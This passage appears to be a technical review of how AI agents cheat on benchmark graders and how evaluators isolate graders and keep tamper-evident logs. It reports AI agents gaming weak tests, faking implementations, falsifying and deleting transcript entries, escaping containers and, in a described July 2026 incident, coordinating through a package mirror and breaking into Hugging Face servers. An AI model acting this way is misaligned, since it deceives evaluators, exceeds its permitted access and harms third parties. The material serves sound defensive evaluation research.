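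Running the tests in a fresh container gets rid of the background processes and altered tools that the agent left in its own. SWE-bench's grading software, now in version 5.0.1, uses a fresh container but still relies on the test output. A patch can print lines that look like passing tests, according to a note in the software's code that Houlamy and colleagues cite. The software catches these lines only if the test command also exits with an error.

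Harbor (2026) introduced separate grading containers in May 2026, and DeepSWE v1.1 uses them. Harbor copies over the files that the task's author lists, and the tests run on those files instead of the agent's whole container. Prime Intellect, whose software also runs Harbor tasks, removes the agent's environment before separate grading begins. A clean container also makes honest results more reliable. AISI's *PaperBench Scoring Design* moves the agent's script for reproducing a research paper to a clean sandbox, because in the original sandbox the script might have accidentally depended on packages or files left elsewhere on the machine.

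Even in a fresh container, the submitted code runs next to the tests. Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zeng and colleagues (2026) moved the grader into a separate container and hardened it over several rounds. The strongest attacker that could read the grading code still succeeded in 63% of its attempts on their Terminal-Bench tasks.

Inspect runs its scoring code in the main evaluation process on the host, where the agent can't change it. Only the commands that the scoring code requests run in the sandbox container. But a scorer that has to execute the agent's code typically does so in the sandbox where the agent worked, so the agent can still change what the scorer measures.

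Reading files that the agent wrote also puts a trusted process at risk. AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists several repairs to Inspect from October. Inspect stopped unpacking agent-controlled archives on the host and began blocking containers from writing to host folders by default. It also tightened file reads, because a link planted in the sandbox could have made a privileged process read a protected file. Evaluators need version 0.3.286 or later to get all three repairs.

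| Where the grader runs | Example | What the agent's code can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's container | Harbor's default, used by Terminal-Bench 2.0 | The tests, the tools they use and the file that holds the score |
| In the agent's container, under another user account | METR's Task Standard | Whatever the permissions leave open, or everything if the agent gains administrator rights |
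| In a fresh container | SWE-bench 5.0.1; Harbor's separate mode | The tests and their output, once the submitted code is running |
| In a trusted process that sends commands to the agent's container | Inspect 0.3.287 | The evidence that the process reads from the container |
| In a trusted process, with the code in a fresh container | SplitBench | The values that the code returns |

### How much each kind of isolation removes

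In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) estimated how many known exploits each of these measures would have prevented. They selected 456 runs from more than 31,000 public ones. Three annotators reviewed each run and found exploits in 314 of them. That share is a poor estimate of how often agents cheat, because the collection includes exploits that researchers had deliberately provoked.

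Zheng and colleagues set seven conditions for a sound score. The expected answers must stay hidden, the agent must not control the grader's files or tools, only declared files may reach the grader, and the score must come from a trusted source. Crashes and malformed results must count as failures, nothing may leak from one run to the next, and the grader must accept only the kind of work the benchmark was designed to test. For each exploit, they determined whether a given safeguard would have made it impossible.

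| Measure, used alone | Exposed tasks it would have protected |
|---|---|
| Running the grader in a separate environment | 82–95% for each of the first four conditions |
| Giving the agent a restricted user account | About half, for hidden answers and for the grader's files |
| Making the task's files read-only | A third, for the grader's files |
| Tightening system calls and privileges | 2% |
| Blocking the network | 2% |

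Hiding the grading files until the tests start would have blocked most of the hidden-answer leaks that a separate environment would have, so most of those leaks came from files left in the agent's container. The percentages are probably optimistic, because they only count the past exploits each measure would have blocked, and an agent that finds one route closed may look for another.

The 2% figure for the network is also specific to this collection, in which nearly all exploits were local. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* identifies solutions found on the internet as the most common loophole on its leaderboard. Closing off the web and the project history also lowered scores in Cursor's tests. The 2% is therefore not a good reason to leave the network open when the benchmark is public.

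None of the measures helped when the grader counted a crash as a pass or accepted work that didn't serve the task's purpose. In one Terminal-Bench 3 task, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs. The agent's source file switched off part of that checking. A separate grader rebuilt the project from scratch, as intended, and gave full marks to an invalid proof. In another task, an agent had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer, but it downloaded the hidden answers from a public repository. An honest agent earned the same score, and the grader could not tell the two agents apart from their submissions.

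BenchShield is a monitoring layer for cases like these. Before a run, it maps the ways the agent could influence the score. During the run, it records events from the host's side, such as a protected file becoming visible to the agent, and language models judge the events that need interpretation. Zheng and colleagues tested it on 144 honest and exploiting runs. It reached a verdict on 126 and was right about 121 of them, or 96%. It wrongly flagged three honest runs and classified two exploiting runs as having left an available exploit unused, but it certified no exploiting run as clean. A language model given only the transcript, the task and the score was right 36% of the time.

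The checks that need no language model take under two minutes, and the full procedure costs $5 to $10 per run. Benchmark authors also have to move their tasks to BenchFlow, the framework Zheng and colleagues used to build the system.

### SplitBench on the string-slicing task

SplitBench, a framework by Houlamy and colleagues, closes the gap left when tests run beside the agent's code. The agent works in one container and its code runs in another, and neither container holds the expected answers. In the ABS task, where `"abcdef"[::2]` should return "ace", the agent edits the interpreter's source code and can try its own expressions, but those trials don't count toward the verdict.

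When the agent's container stops, SplitBench captures the files the agent changed by comparing everything in the task's scope, here the interpreter's code repository, with the original image. The scope excludes the repository's test files and build cache, so SplitBench doesn't capture changes to them. It also doesn't capture background processes or altered system tools. The task limits how many files and bytes SplitBench can capture. The comparison runs in a separate container that has no network connection and executes nothing from the workspace. Because this container reads files the agent wrote, SplitBench treats it as possibly compromised and checks its output against the scope and the limits.

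Next, SplitBench puts the captured files on a fresh copy of the original image, builds the modified interpreter once and saves a snapshot. The benchmark's 12 tests for this task use 109 inputs, which SplitBench runs in four groups called cases. Each case starts from its own copy of the snapshot, and SplitBench destroys that copy afterwards, so no case can leave anything behind for another.

The trusted grader then releases the inputs for one case, including `"abcdef"[::2]`, but withholds the expected output, "ace". The submitted code can read the inputs but can't send them to anyone, because its container has no network connection and the agent has already stopped.

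Inside the container, a small program called an adapter runs the interpreter on each expression and reports the result, such as a string with the value "ace" or an error message. The adapter holds no expected values and does not grade the results. Because the submitted code may have taken over the adapter, SplitBench accepts only a single piece of structured data within a size limit, with the fields that the task allows. SplitBench reads the data directly from a container it started and labels the data itself, so the adapter cannot present one case's results as another's.

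Outside the container, the trusted grader checks that the report covers every input in the case and compares each result with the hidden data. For `"abcdef"[::2]`, it requires the string "ace". The attempt passes only if all four cases pass. Crashes, timeouts and malformed reports count as failures. If the container software itself breaks down, the attempt is invalid and has no verdict. SplitBench stores the evidence so that an operator can recompute any verdict.

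The grader checks the values in a report and ignores any claim that the tests passed, so a forged report helps the agent only if its values are right. For a well-tested task, the agent would have to solve the task to get those values. Where the original tests draw random inputs, SplitBench derives the inputs from a secret seed, so an agent can't predict them even if it has read the grading code.

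Some tasks can be graded without running the agent's code. One Terminal-Bench task asks for the winning moves in a picture of a chessboard. SplitBench reads the answer file as data and compares the moves with the hidden answer. This also avoids a fault that Zheng and colleagues' annotators saw repeatedly, in which a grader ran code inside a submitted file when loading it.

### The network proxy and the model's credentials

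An agent needs a connection to its language model, which usually runs on a provider's servers. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), which tests how software agents handle memory across sessions, keeps the scored files out of the agent's container but leaves an ordinary network connection open for model calls. Only an instruction in the prompt tells the agent not to use that connection for anything else.

Inspect calls the model from outside the sandbox and sends commands in, so the container doesn't need a network. The configuration Inspect generates turns the network off. If an evaluator supplies a custom configuration instead, Docker provides internet access unless the evaluator turns it off. Turning off the container's network doesn't affect tools that run outside the sandbox, such as Inspect's own web search.

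SplitBench runs the agent inside the container and gives it at most two ways out, both through trusted programs in separate containers. A relay passes the agent's requests on to the model provider and attaches the provider's key to each one, which keeps the key out of the agent's container. Unless the operator changes the settings, the relay accepts only requests for the model's output. This blocks file storage on the provider's shared account, where one run could leave notes for the next, and web searches on the provider's servers, which the laboratory's network rules cannot control.

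The other program is a proxy that allows connections to the domains on the task's list, such as a package repository. It rejects a listed domain if it resolves to an internal address, and rejects encrypted connections that name a different host. Firewall rules keep both programs from reaching the host machine, even if an attacker takes over the programs.

The proxy can check where a connection goes but not what it carries, so an agent can still misuse a permitted service, as OpenAI's agents did with the package mirror. Houlamy and colleagues suggest approving individual requests instead of whole domains, but the proxy would then have to decrypt the traffic.

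### Rewardkit Worker and MirrorCode

Harbor has moved in a similar direction. Its grading toolkit, Rewardkit, normally runs in the container with the agent's work and, Harbor says, writes the score there. In October 2026, after an audit of Terminal-Bench's graders, Harbor's developers proposed the Rewardkit Worker, which lets a grader run submitted code under a restricted user account in the grading container. Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt it.

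The Worker and SplitBench both follow the principle that submitted code should not report its own result, but the Worker leaves the expected answers in the container where that code runs. File permissions protect the answers, but an agent whose code gains administrator rights could read them. All of a task's test cases also share that container. Each task's author decides whether to use the Worker and what to trust, and the Worker's design document warns that a grader that relies on the submitted program's exit code can still pass bad work. Existing Harbor tasks should be easier to adapt to the Worker than to SplitBench, which requires rewriting the grader for every task.

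MirrorCode, a 2026 benchmark in which agents rebuild a program from its behaviour alone, compares outputs outside the containers that run the agent's code. This is simple to do because every task is tested the same way, by whether the new program's output matches the original's. SplitBench, by contrast, has to work with whatever tests a benchmark already has.

### Converting two benchmarks

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert every task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, and succeeded with 180 of 202. One Claude Opus 5.5 agent rewrote each task's grading and another looked for ways to break the result, until the second agent approved. For the slicing task, the adapter had about 300 lines of code and the trusted grader had 259.

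The median conversion took just under two hours and would have cost about $10 at public prices. All 180 together would have cost about $3,000. These figures exclude later changes to finished conversions and the agents that coordinated the work. The reviewing agent found something to correct in 173 of the 180 conversions and at least one security problem in 67.

Of the 22 tasks that did not convert, 14 conflicted with the design. Four set a speed target, which SplitBench cannot check because the submitted code controls the container where the timing would run. Five needed special privileges or system folders, three asked for a running process such as a server, and two required results outside any folder that SplitBench could capture. The other eight failed for practical reasons, such as files that were too large or a benchmark solution that failed the benchmark's own tests.

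If a task provides a running service, such as a database, in its own container, Harbor can stop the agent's container and then copy the evidence out of the service's container. The agent cannot write directly to that container's files, so the evidence is trustworthy as long as the agent never managed to run code there. In a task with several steps, this works only for the last step, because the agent's container must keep running until then. A server that the agent sets up is harder to grade, because all its output comes from an environment the agent controls.

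To check whether the converted tasks grade like the originals, Houlamy and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempt all of them. They then graded the same files with SplitBench and with the benchmarks' original graders. The results agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed the test files or added tests that did not compile. SplitBench ignores such files, but the original graders ran them. In five others, the original grader counted crashed tests as passes. In the last, the code behaved differently from run to run.

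The 98.7% figure excludes seven comparisons in which SplitBench wrongly rejected the submitted files. Counting those as disagreements lowers it to 98.2%. Agreement also does not show whether the tests are any good, because both graders apply the same ones. The agents passed about as many tasks under SplitBench as natively, with a difference of two to eight tasks per run.

The converting agent also wrote attacks against each conversion, and Houlamy and colleagues admitted a conversion only if it rejected all of them. SplitBench accepted none of the 429 attacks, as this rule guaranteed. The native graders accepted 230, so just over half of the attacks would have worked on the benchmarks as published.

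### What still got through

After the conversions were finished, Houlamy and colleagues ran a fairer test by telling Claude Opus 5.5 to pass each task without solving it. The model made one attempt with a description of SplitBench's design and another in which it could also read the task's grading code. It could never read the hidden data. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. SplitBench rejected 84% of the completed attempts made with only the description and 75% of those made with the code as well. The table gives the causes of the 64 passes.

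| Cause of the pass | Design description only (139 attempts) | Grading code as well (168 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |
| Error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 |
| Faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Public answers only | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 22 | 42 |

Weak tests account for 47 of the 64. One task asked the agent to count the tokens in a dataset, but the test only checked that the right number appeared somewhere in the answer file, so a file containing millions of numbers passed. Another task's test checked saving and loading data within a single running program, and accepted code that never saved anything. These passes are gaming rather than tampering, and the native graders also accepted 40 of the 47.

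The weak tests affected 34 tasks, 29 of them from Terminal-Bench. Those 29 are 43% of the converted Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with about 4% for DeepSWE, so the share of affected tasks depends heavily on how well a benchmark's tests are written.

Careful checking had not prevented this. According to *every benchmark is broken*, which describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, people had spent an average of three hours reviewing each task, and the benchmark's developers had also set an adversarial agent to cheat on the tasks. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks and published corrections as version 2.1. Scores then rose by up to 12 percentage points, which suggests that many of the defects had caused good work to fail. Terminal-Bench has had further versions since, and the latest has a hardened grader.

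In the three faked implementations, the submitted code produced the expected values without implementing the feature the task asked for. The adapter has to load that code to run it, so the two share a process and the code can interfere with the adapter. In one case, the task was to add rolling-window statistics to a software library, and the submission sent the test inputs to another library that already calculated those statistics. In another, the expected results were so easy to work out from the task and the grading code that the submission could write the adapter's report itself. Keeping the answers on the trusted side doesn't help when an attacker can work them out or use another program to compute them, so such tasks need stricter tests.

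In twelve passes, the attacker relied only on published answers that it had remembered from training or found online. Both benchmarks are public, including their tests, so an agent that has seen the DeepSWE repository could know even "ace". Terminal-Bench now gives no credit for solutions found on the internet, but this rule works only if someone notices them. To rule out such solutions, an evaluator needs unpublished test inputs.

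The two conversion errors were simpler. In one task, the converted grader never tested the server that the agent was supposed to set up. In the chess task, a comment in the grading code revealed the answer. The reviewing agent missed both errors. Houlamy and colleagues recommend that a person check each conversion unless the benchmark goes through an attack campaign like theirs.

They also attacked the native graders, but the model's safeguards interrupted 264 of the 360 attempts, so the results are only a rough guide. Of the 96 attempts that finished, 71 passed the native grader without solving the task, and SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 when it graded the same files.

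The campaign did not test the isolation layer. The attacker's instructions forbade it to escape the container or attack the relay or the proxy, because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped it from working at all. SplitBench's design assumes that agents cannot escape their containers, but during the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take control of the host machine. SplitBench runs on Docker, and on a machine with such a flaw, an agent could reach the hidden data and the grader directly.

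Operators can reduce this risk by installing security updates promptly or by replacing the containers with small virtual machines, which SplitBench's design allows, but agents have found new bugs in virtual machines too. A stronger sandbox also wouldn't have stopped most of the documented attacks on graders, because those attacks used files and services that the benchmark had placed within the agent's reach.

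## Logs that an agent cannot rewrite

A grader beyond an agent's reach can still pass an answer that the agent copied. Only the log of the run can then show where the answer came from, and an agent that can rewrite the log can make a copied answer look like honest work. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI spent days trying to do this.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can break into software. Each task specifies a vulnerability in a target program, and the agent must use it to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full abilities, so it left out some of the safeguards it applies to its products. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. But the sandboxes installed software from a shared package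 mirror, and agents had been leaving notes for one another there since May.

In its technical report, OpenAI lists several early signs of trouble. An internal team saw message-board activity in late May, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant it was. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, heavy use by agents brought the mirror down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents set up a new message board.

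METR, investigating with a researcher from Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the main board by 13 July. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve as intended. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

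Within hours, the agents had worked out the correct flags without breaking into the targets. OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag, so submitting them would have earned a perfect score. But the agents had read the benchmark's published paper, which describes a further check on whether the agent used the intended vulnerability. They wrongly concluded that a model would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had found the flag another way.

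The agents therefore organised large projects to get around a check that did not exist. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, while others worked on falsifying transcripts or tampering with the grading process. METR estimates that these projects made up most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face began. The projects led to the attack because the agents hoped to find details of the scorer on Hugging Face's servers. METR also estimates that about 60% of the agents mainly wanted to understand the evaluator and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts, though the two motives were hard to tell apart. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions.

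Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI began the investigation that led it to its own agents only after an alert on 19 July.

### Falsified transcripts

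METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and found clear evidence in at least 96 of them, or about 7%, that the agent had falsified tool calls, so the transcript did not match what it had actually run. Every case it found was a small test and easy to spot. METR found no agent that had falsified many entries to reach a larger goal, and none that had changed earlier entries, although some tried. At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. The agents that explained their reasons wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people.

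Some agents noticed that they could edit the copies of the log inside their own containers. They correctly concluded that a scorer would not rely on those copies, but a few deleted entries anyway. The deletions had no effect because the main record was stored elsewhere.

The 7% figure does not apply to OpenAI's agents in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and it selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board and the rest by looking for signs of the intrusion. The count of 96 is a minimum, because METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts and the model missed several falsified entries that METR found in other ways. More careful falsification would have been harder to detect. METR also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, misled the investigators.

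Most of the transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because a container had reset. The investigation covered the period up to 13 July, but agents gained control of more of OpenAI's infrastructure in the following days. METR's only payment for the work was free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report.

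OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with these findings. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Yet the transcripts that METR examined came from OpenAI, and METR expected that a model grading the runs would have used similar ones. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record. They could also be right if OpenAI means that no entries were altered after the log stored them, in which case some entries were already false when they were stored.

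### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and began cutting the research sandboxes off from other systems. It later removed the package mirror from the sandboxes. High-risk code written by models must now run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. This code may not reach the internet directly or through another service, and OpenAI has added controls to stop it from changing its own network boundaries. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining shared services.

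OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the reasoning and actions of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model is trained or evaluated with tools. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI calculates that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using lessons from the incident.

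The monitor also gives agents a reason to falsify their transcripts. In July they had nothing to gain by doing so, because no scorer read the transcripts. Now that a program examines what the agents did, OpenAI has more need of a record that they cannot influence.

### Where to record a run

An evaluator can record a run in the agent's own files, in the software that runs its tools, on the host machine, or at a relay between the agent and its model. The record from each place is incomplete in a different way.

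| Who records | What the log contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own account of the work and any files it saves | Whatever the agent leaves out or gets wrong; the agent can also edit the files later |
| The tool runner | The model's replies, its tool calls and their results | Messages that the runner drops; results that were already false when the runner received them |
| The host | The programs that started, the files that changed and whether each program reported an error | What the model wrote and what the programs' output meant |
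| A relay | Every request to the model and every reply | What the tools really did; results that never go back to the model, such as the last one in a run |

The tool runner, often called a harness, usually writes the only record of what an agent did. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found this to be true of all of them. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, and the other three kept just an append-only log that the harness itself wrote.

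A log can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, this and one other kind of rejection left gaps in 19 logs, all of which looked complete.

Dai and colleagues found the gaps because they had kept a second log, which they call a ledger. It combined a relay's copy of all traffic to and from the model with a host's record of programs and files. A relay like SplitBench's, which already forwards every model request, could keep the same kind of copy.

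One of their experiments shows why the ledger needs both sources. In 14 runs, they altered the output of any failing test so that it appeared to pass, before the model or the harness received it. The relay recorded the false result because the harness passed it on to the model, but the host's log still showed that the test program had ended with an error. This mismatch exposed the alteration in all 11 runs that had a failing result to alter, and the check raised no false alarms in 14 unaltered runs.

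The host's record is useful only if the agent cannot take over the host. According to OpenAI, on 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine running its container. It could then have interfered with any log kept there. A recorder beneath the virtual machine, or on a separate system that the agent acted on, would have been harder to reach.

The company that serves the model may also keep a copy of each request. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. The provider's copy helps an evaluator testing another company's model, because neither the agent nor the evaluator can change it. OpenAI was testing its own models, so its copy would not have been independent in the same way.

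*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for investigating incidents involving several agents, adds recorders for messages between agents, changes to their memory and delegation of work. The recorders number their entries separately for each channel, so a missing number reveals an omission as soon as the next entry arrives. They can cover only the channels the designer knows about. A recorder on an official messaging tool would have captured nothing from OpenAI's message board, because the agents were using a package mirror. A recorder of tool calls would have captured the commands, but somebody would still have had to recognise them as messages.

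### Storing the log out of reach

After capturing an entry, the evaluator has to protect it from later changes. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards, covers this in control AU-9. One of the stricter versions of that control, reproduced in STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components*, calls for storing the records on a physically different system, so that an intruder who takes over the original machine doesn't automatically gain control of its log. According to STIGViewer, the control also covers the logging software's settings. This matters because an agent that can switch logging off can hide its actions without altering any entries.

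The recorder should be able to send entries to the other machine but not read, change or delete them once they arrive. Some organisations enforce this with hardware that can carry data only one way. The recorder should also send each entry immediately. If it sends the log once an hour, an agent that takes over the recorder's machine can alter up to an hour of entries before they leave. Immediate transfer also preserves entries that a container reset would erase.

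The recorder needs its own credentials, which the agent must not be able to obtain and which should only permit adding entries. Dai and colleagues gave the relay's log and the host's log separate database accounts, and confined each run to a network whose only exit was the relay. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs where they enforced this. OpenAI's sandboxes shared one credential for the package mirror, and in June agents used it as a starting point for gaining administrator access.

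Append-only storage lets a system add new entries but not change or delete old ones. The strongest form is hardware that can write each part of a disk or tape only once, which Open Security Architecture lists among NIST's options for AU-9. If software enforces the restriction, an administrator can usually remove it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that when an organisation keeps such a log on its own systems, anyone who relies on the log still has to trust the organisation.

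### A chain of three entries

Separate storage preserves the log, whereas a hash chain can only reveal that somebody has changed it. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short number called a digest, and changing the data almost always changes the digest. In a hash chain, the logger calculates each digest from the new entry and the previous digest, so each digest depends on all the earlier entries too.

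Suppose a log records how many of a program's 12 tests failed in three successive test runs: 5, then 2, then 4. A toy hash function is enough to show how the chain works. It multiplies the previous digest by 31, adds the new entry, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder. With a starting digest of 1, the calculation is:

- entry 5: 31 × 1 + 5 = 36, which leaves 36
- entry 2: 31 × 36 + 2 = 1,118, which leaves 7
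- entry 4: 31 × 7 + 4 = 221, which leaves 19

The log stores the entries 5, 2 and 4 with the digests 36, 7 and 19. If somebody changes the 2 to a 0 but leaves the digests alone, a checker who recalculates them will detect the change, because the second digest comes out as 5 and the log has 7. The checker will also detect if somebody removes the middle entry, because the 4 then follows the 5 and its digest comes out as 9, but the log has 19.

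Someone who can also rewrite the digests can hide the change. After changing the 2 to a 0, they replace the digest 7 with 5 and the final digest 19 with 58, and the chain is consistent again. Only a checker who has kept the original final digest somewhere else can tell that it should be 19.

Deleting the last entry requires no calculation. The log then holds 5 and 2 with the digests 36 and 7, as it did before the final test run, and the program appears to have finished with two failures instead of four. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening the work of AI agents that design genomes, explains that a valid chain remains valid when entries are cut off its end. The checker therefore needs a checkpoint from outside the log that gives the number of entries and the final digest, which are 3 and 19 in this example.

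| Change | Exposed by the chain alone? | Exposed by an outside checkpoint of 3 entries and digest 19? |
|---|---|---|
| Change or remove the middle entry, leaving the digests alone | Yes | Yes |
| Change the middle entry and recalculate the digests | No | Yes |
| Delete the last entry | No | Yes |
| Add a false fourth entry with a correct digest | No | Only if the checker knows that the log ended at three |
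| Record a false number of failures in the first place | No | No |

The toy function has only 101 possible digests, so anyone could quickly find a false entry with the same digest as the original. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible digests and is designed to make such a search infeasible.

### Keys that protect the past

A logger can also use a secret key to calculate a code for each entry. Anyone who can write to the log without having the key cannot produce valid codes. This protection fails if an agent takes over the logging machine and finds the key there, because it can then recalculate the codes for the whole log.

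Forward-secure logging limits the damage by changing the key after every entry. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes the original scheme, which Schneier and Kelsey published in 1999. The logger calculates each new key from the old one,

K₂ = F(K₁), K₃ = F(K₂), and so on,

and then erases the old key. F is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose an agent takes over the machine after the log has stored two entries. It finds K₃ but cannot work back to K₁ or K₂, so it cannot forge new versions of those entries. A checker who has kept K₁ on another machine can recalculate the later keys and verify the codes. Checking the millionth entry means going through all the keys before it, which is slow for long logs.

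Forward security does not protect log entries written after the takeover. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) explains that an attacker who holds the current key can add any entries it likes. The earlier entries may still show how the takeover happened. According to METR, the agents' transcripts from the July incident showed them preparing to falsify records, even though some later entries were false.

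An intruder may also be able to delete the most recent entries, since the codes on the remaining ones stay valid. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes schemes that prevent this by combining the codes into one for the whole log, which the logger replaces whenever it adds an entry. An intruder who deletes the last entry would need the previous combined code, which the logger has already overwritten. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) presents Nitro, a system that also prevents such deletions but only partly protects against an attacker who extracts the keys from the machine's memory by indirect means.

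### Timestamps and published checkpoints

A timestamp from an independent service shows that a set of log entries existed by a certain time. The logger sends the service its latest digest, and the service signs the digest together with the current time, without seeing the entries. Because the digest covers the whole chain, one signature covers every earlier entry. Someone who rewrites the log on Friday cannot obtain a signature dated Wednesday for the new version. A timestamp does not show that an entry is true, or that the logger wrote it soon after the event.

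Checkpoints protect the log only if whoever rewrites it cannot also replace them. An agent that controls the logging machine could replace a checkpoint stored there, and a dishonest operator could replace one stored anywhere in its own organisation. Sardianos and colleagues propose publishing checkpoints continuously in a public append-only log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines a local hash chain with regular checkpoints on a blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers maintain. Any outside party that keeps the checkpoints safe can serve the same purpose. *BioFirewall*'s software can accept an outside checkpoint, but its developers do not run a service to store them, so users who don't arrange outside storage themselves are not protected from an administrator who rewrites the chain.

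If the logger publishes a checkpoint after every 100 entries, an intruder can remove up to 99 recent entries without contradicting any checkpoint. More frequent checkpoints leave fewer entries exposed. The recorder can also send an empty entry every minute, so that the evaluator can tell from a missing entry that logging has stopped.

### Intact logs with false entries

These protections apply to an entry after the recorder has written it, so they cannot make a false entry true. Dai and colleagues tested this by making a harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The harness also built a hash chain over its record, and the chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

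A comparison with the outside ledger exposed all 28. Software checked for messages in the ledger but missing from the harness's record, which indicated omissions, and for messages in the record but not in the ledger, which indicated inventions or changes. In a stricter test, Dai and colleagues fixed the rules for the comparison before collecting any records. The software found 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for inventions raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

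The comparison depends on good rules. In an earlier test, the software wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until Dai and colleagues extended its list of exceptions. They also gave a model the rules and asked it to add false messages that would pass. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded. After a one-line change to the software, all 50 attempts in a further round failed.

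These runs lasted at most seven minutes each, and the harness had no access to the ledger, whereas OpenAI's agents worked for days and took over parts of the infrastructure around them. The results therefore show how well the comparison works while the ledger is out of reach, but not how hard it would be to keep it there. The ledger needed to be slightly larger than the records it checked, and in the format Dai and colleagues used, it was nearly three times their size.

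Standards for agent logs are still in draft. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes a draft at the IETF, the body that sets many internet standards, for an audit format with a hash chain and optional signatures. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examine another IETF draft, which requires audit records to be tamper-evident. They point out that such a record may still be incomplete, since it does not show events that nobody recorded. To test for completeness, an auditor needs a separate record that the agent does not write and in which every relevant action must appear.

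Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window and the mail gateway's log shows that the email went out, but the server that issues permissions has no record of an approval that covers it. The firm's claim would be false even if the agent's log were intact. The gateway's log is a good check on the number of external emails because they all have to pass through the gateway. If the agent found a way to send emails without using the gateway, an auditor who compared the agent's log with the gateway's could miss them.

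## Finding tampering after the fact

An auditor can compare an agent's log with a mail gateway's log to find mismatches that the agent failed to prevent. Similarly, if an agent could reach some of the tests or graders during a run, an evaluator can check afterwards for changed files, code that passes only the tests the agent could see, and forbidden actions in the transcript.

The easiest check is to fingerprint files. Before the run, the evaluator computes a digest of each test file and grading script, stores the digests where the agent can't reach them, and compares them with new ones afterwards. This check misses an agent that restores the original file before the evaluator computes the new digest. It also misses new files unless the evaluator fingerprints the list of files too. For example, Wang and colleagues added a nine-line file to SWE-bench projects without changing any existing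 test file.

The evaluator should take the second fingerprint before restoring any files, because restoring them removes the evidence of tampering. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old transcripts and found that five models had edited test files that SWE-bench restores before grading, OpenAI's o4-mini most often. A fingerprint taken before the files were restored would have recorded those failed attempts.

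Regrading covers changes the evaluator did not think to fingerprint. The evaluator copies the submitted files into a clean environment and grades them again with the original tests. If a pass becomes a failure, something in the agent's environment may have produced the pass. This had happened in most of the disagreements between SplitBench and the native graders. But regrading doesn't expose a submission that contains the expected answers. Held-out tests can, because the agent never sees them and can't write special cases for them.

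### EvilGenie's three detectors

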